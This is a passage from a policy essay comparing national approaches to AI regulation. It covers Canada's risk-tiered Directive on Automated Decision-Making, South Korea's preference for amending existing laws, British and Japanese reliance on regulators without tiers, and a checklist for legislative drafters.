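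These sector rules are not always more precise than general ones. The medical council's ban on AI systems that communicate a diagnosis directly to a patient is easy to understand and check, but Anatel's principle of fairness is as open to interpretation as anything in the AI Act. The measures also leave gaps between sectors. None covers a shop that uses software to rank job applicants, and the medical council has authority over doctors and medical institutions but not software companies in general.

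Canada's rules also vary by sector. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. A retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants faces no such federal deadline.

If this approach fails, regulators will pass complaints to one another, or two of them will give a company conflicting instructions about the same product. A coordinator can reduce these conflicts. *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy* (Ziosi, Roberts, Guedes and colleagues, 2024) reports that Israel, for example, planned a coordination centre and a common risk-management tool for its regulators. But a coordinator cannot fill a gap if no regulator has power over the company.

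### Building on a procedure the state already runs

Since 2019, Canada has applied risk tiers to decisions by federal departments, but not companies, about matters such as permits, benefits and immigration. The tiers were set by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that makes rules for the federal administration. Administrative law already required officials to follow a fair procedure, with more safeguards for decisions that matter more. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* divided that range of safeguards into four levels.

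The directive took effect in April 2019 and applied to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. It covers any tool that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision. South Korea's guideline, by contrast, often removes the high-impact duties in that situation.

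Before using a system, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover effects on people's rights, health and income, how easily the department could reverse a decision, and where the data came from. The department's risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. The table combines the current score bands with the requirements in the directive's 2023 text.

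| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Outside review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and continuing | A person | At least one expert | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | A person | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

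At levels III and IV, the department must also include specific points for human intervention in the process. At level II and above, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At every level, it must test for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk gets 15 percent off its risk score. Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims scores 90 points:

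90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is level III

If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the calculation changes:

(90 × 0.85) ÷ 169 = 45%, which is level II

The system may now refuse claims without a person making the final decision. The discount rewards departments for consulting people and checking their data, but neither necessarily helps a claimant whose circumstances are too unusual for the software to handle. A legislature that copied the scoring could use the discounted score to set the requirements for paperwork and outside review, but use the original score to determine whether a person must make the final decision.

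The instruction that officials must choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question is harder to defend. If this took six points off the benefits system's original 90, the system would score just under 50 percent and fall to level II without any discount. A department that knew less about its system would therefore face fewer duties. Assigning the highest score to an unknown answer would give officials a reason to find the answer.

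There is limited evidence of compliance with the directive. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reports that, early on, a newspaper found only one submitted assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. Departments have published more since then, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department. That could mean the department automates more decisions than other departments or that it follows the directive more faithfully.

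No public audit appears to have settled which it is, and the number of published assessments is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems need one. *Bureaucratic Silences*, a 2026 study of Canada's federal AI register, notes that impact assessments depend on institutional incentives and how officials carry them out. Comparing the register with the published assessments would be a useful first check, although some registered systems make no decisions about people.

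The Secretariat's own *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official sign a report on each system before use and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. The government appears to have adopted at least the report, because the assessment tool's May 2026 instructions refer to a reporting duty with the same section number. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting the NIST framework to Canada.

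The review also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and each instance of a person overriding a system. Such records would help show whether human oversight changes anything. Another proposal listed unacceptable uses, including social scoring, emotion recognition, collecting images of faces from the internet and predicting crimes from profiling alone. Seven of the eight practices banned in the original AI Act have a close counterpart on that list. Canada's government had left the European bans out of AIDA, but its officials were considering most of them for the government's own systems.

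A directive is quick to change, and this one requires a review every two years. It binds only federal institutions, so it does nothing for people rejected for private jobs or loans. The government also enforces it against itself, through internal sanctions. *Carney's AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services*, an April 2026 article in Policy Options, cited immigration errors and failures in social assistance as reasons to keep human judgment in public services. If another country copied the directive, the clearest sign of failure, apart from missing assessments, would be a cluster of scores just below 51 percent, the threshold at which a human must make the decision.

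### Amending existing laws first

On 6 November 2026, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation. Under it, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act, another existing law or the regulations under them before proposing a new act (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The framework allows separate laws for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover, and for areas where speed matters to industry, such as AI data centres.

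The committee was reacting to a sharp rise in bills that mentioned AI. Members and the government had introduced 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, or between four and five times as many a month. Separate acts could give the same company overlapping duties under different definitions. An amendment can also use existing powers and penalties. For instance, the Assembly could put a duty to test loan models for bias into credit law, where lenders could not avoid it by arguing that they provide loans rather than AI.

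Amendments can still produce a patchwork. 안 counted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act from between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would make companies set limits on what AI agents may do, another would require security checks before public bodies use AI, and a third would drop the labelling duty when AI only corrects colours or fills in a background. The committee can ask ministries to follow its framework, but it cannot control what Assembly members propose.

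Under the framework, ministries should also clarify companies' existing duties rather than add new ones. Quick legislation is allowed when misuse of AI poses an actual danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. This condition suits a deepfake scandal better than a biased hiring tool, because rejected applicants rarely learn that software treated them unfairly. If nobody collects evidence of such harm, the condition may never be met. ZDNet Korea reported that at the Seoul seminar in November, Jeong Jun-hwa of the Assembly's research service recommended estimating a rule's social and economic effects before enacting it. That assessment could include a search for unreported harms.

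This approach will have failed if the amendments keep clarifying companies' duties without closing the known gaps. An early test is whether the Assembly fixes the treatment of lenders that build their own AI, which it could do by changing a definition.

### Doing without tiers

The British government rejected risk tiers in 2023, saying in a policy paper that Park quotes that it would "not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". It asked existing regulators to apply common principles to the results of AI in particular uses. Japan relies most on cooperation. Its 2025 AI law sets up a national strategy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but contains no fines.

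Privacy, product safety and discrimination law still apply to AI in both countries. Without a high-risk class, companies don't have to argue about whether they belong in it, and regulators can act on harms that nobody thought to list. Governments can also wait to see which European duties prove useful. But nobody has to test or document a system before using it unless another law requires it, so a regulator investigating a biased loan model may find that the lender kept no records.

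Japan's model may also be harder to copy than it looks. Ziosi and colleagues, writing before the 2025 law, attributed Japanese companies' expected compliance to a long history of trust between government and business. Borrowing the voluntary guidance without that trust would be the same mistake as borrowing European duties without inspectors. If companies ignored the guidance, the government would have no further step to take.

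### General or context-specific rules

Park argues that general AI laws treat very different systems as if they caused the same harm. A self-driving car mainly threatens safety and a loan model mainly threatens fairness, yet European high-risk systems all face the same duties on data, records, oversight, accuracy and security. Park would set different objectives for different systems. Those that act on their own would have to be safe, those that allocate jobs or loans fair and explainable, and those that help decide punishments accurate and explainable. For generative AI, the aims would be to limit misuse and infringement.

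The argument against a uniform package is convincing, and Europe accepted part of it when it largely moved machinery into a separate law. But that doesn't mean every country should leave AI to sector regulators. A general law can cover both hiring software, which employers in every industry use, and lenders that aren't banks, which may fall outside the banking regulator's reach.

Park's categories also apply across sectors. The category for allocating jobs and loans would cover a factory, a university and a bank. A legislature could therefore write a single law with different duties for each kind of task, and leave specialists to apply it in sectors that have them. The legislature would still have to decide which duties each category needs, and a system that performs several kinds of task would still be hard to categorize.

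Park's own historical example supports a mixture of general and specific rules. Britain's Locomotive Act 1865 required somebody to walk ahead of each vehicle with a red flag, and legislators later replaced such precautions with better rules on safety, liability and insurance. Many of those rules apply to cars in general, and further rules apply to taxis and lorries.

### A checklist for a drafter

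The order follows the decisions a drafter has to make, beginning with the ones that can invalidate the rest.

1. Establish who may regulate each use and who may create the authority. Brazil's Senate gave the ANPD duties that only the president may propose, and Canada's Parliament had limited power over local employers.
2. Name the regulated uses in the bill and let the government update them under stated criteria. Canadian legislators first received AIDA without a list and could not tell whom it would regulate.
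3. Cover organisations that build AI for their own use. South Korean lenders can argue that they provide only loans.
4. State whether a person's involvement changes a system's class, and require records of how often that person departs from its output. South Korea's guideline can remove the high-impact duties without a clear test of whether the review is real.
5. Tell people when AI affects a serious decision about them, and guarantee review by a human. Brazil kept the word "review" in its data protection law but lost the human reviewer.
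6. Separate enforcement from promotion, and allow fines for a first breach that exceed the cost of complying. South Korea's science ministry does both jobs and can fine most high-impact breaches only after a company disobeys an order.
7. Schedule the standards and guidance before the duties, with a fixed final date for both. Europe had to postpone its high-risk rules, and South Korea suspended most enforcement while its criteria remained unfinished.
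8. Measure the harm before the duties begin. South Korea's act took effect without a published baseline for unfair hiring or lending, so later improvements will be hard to attribute to it.
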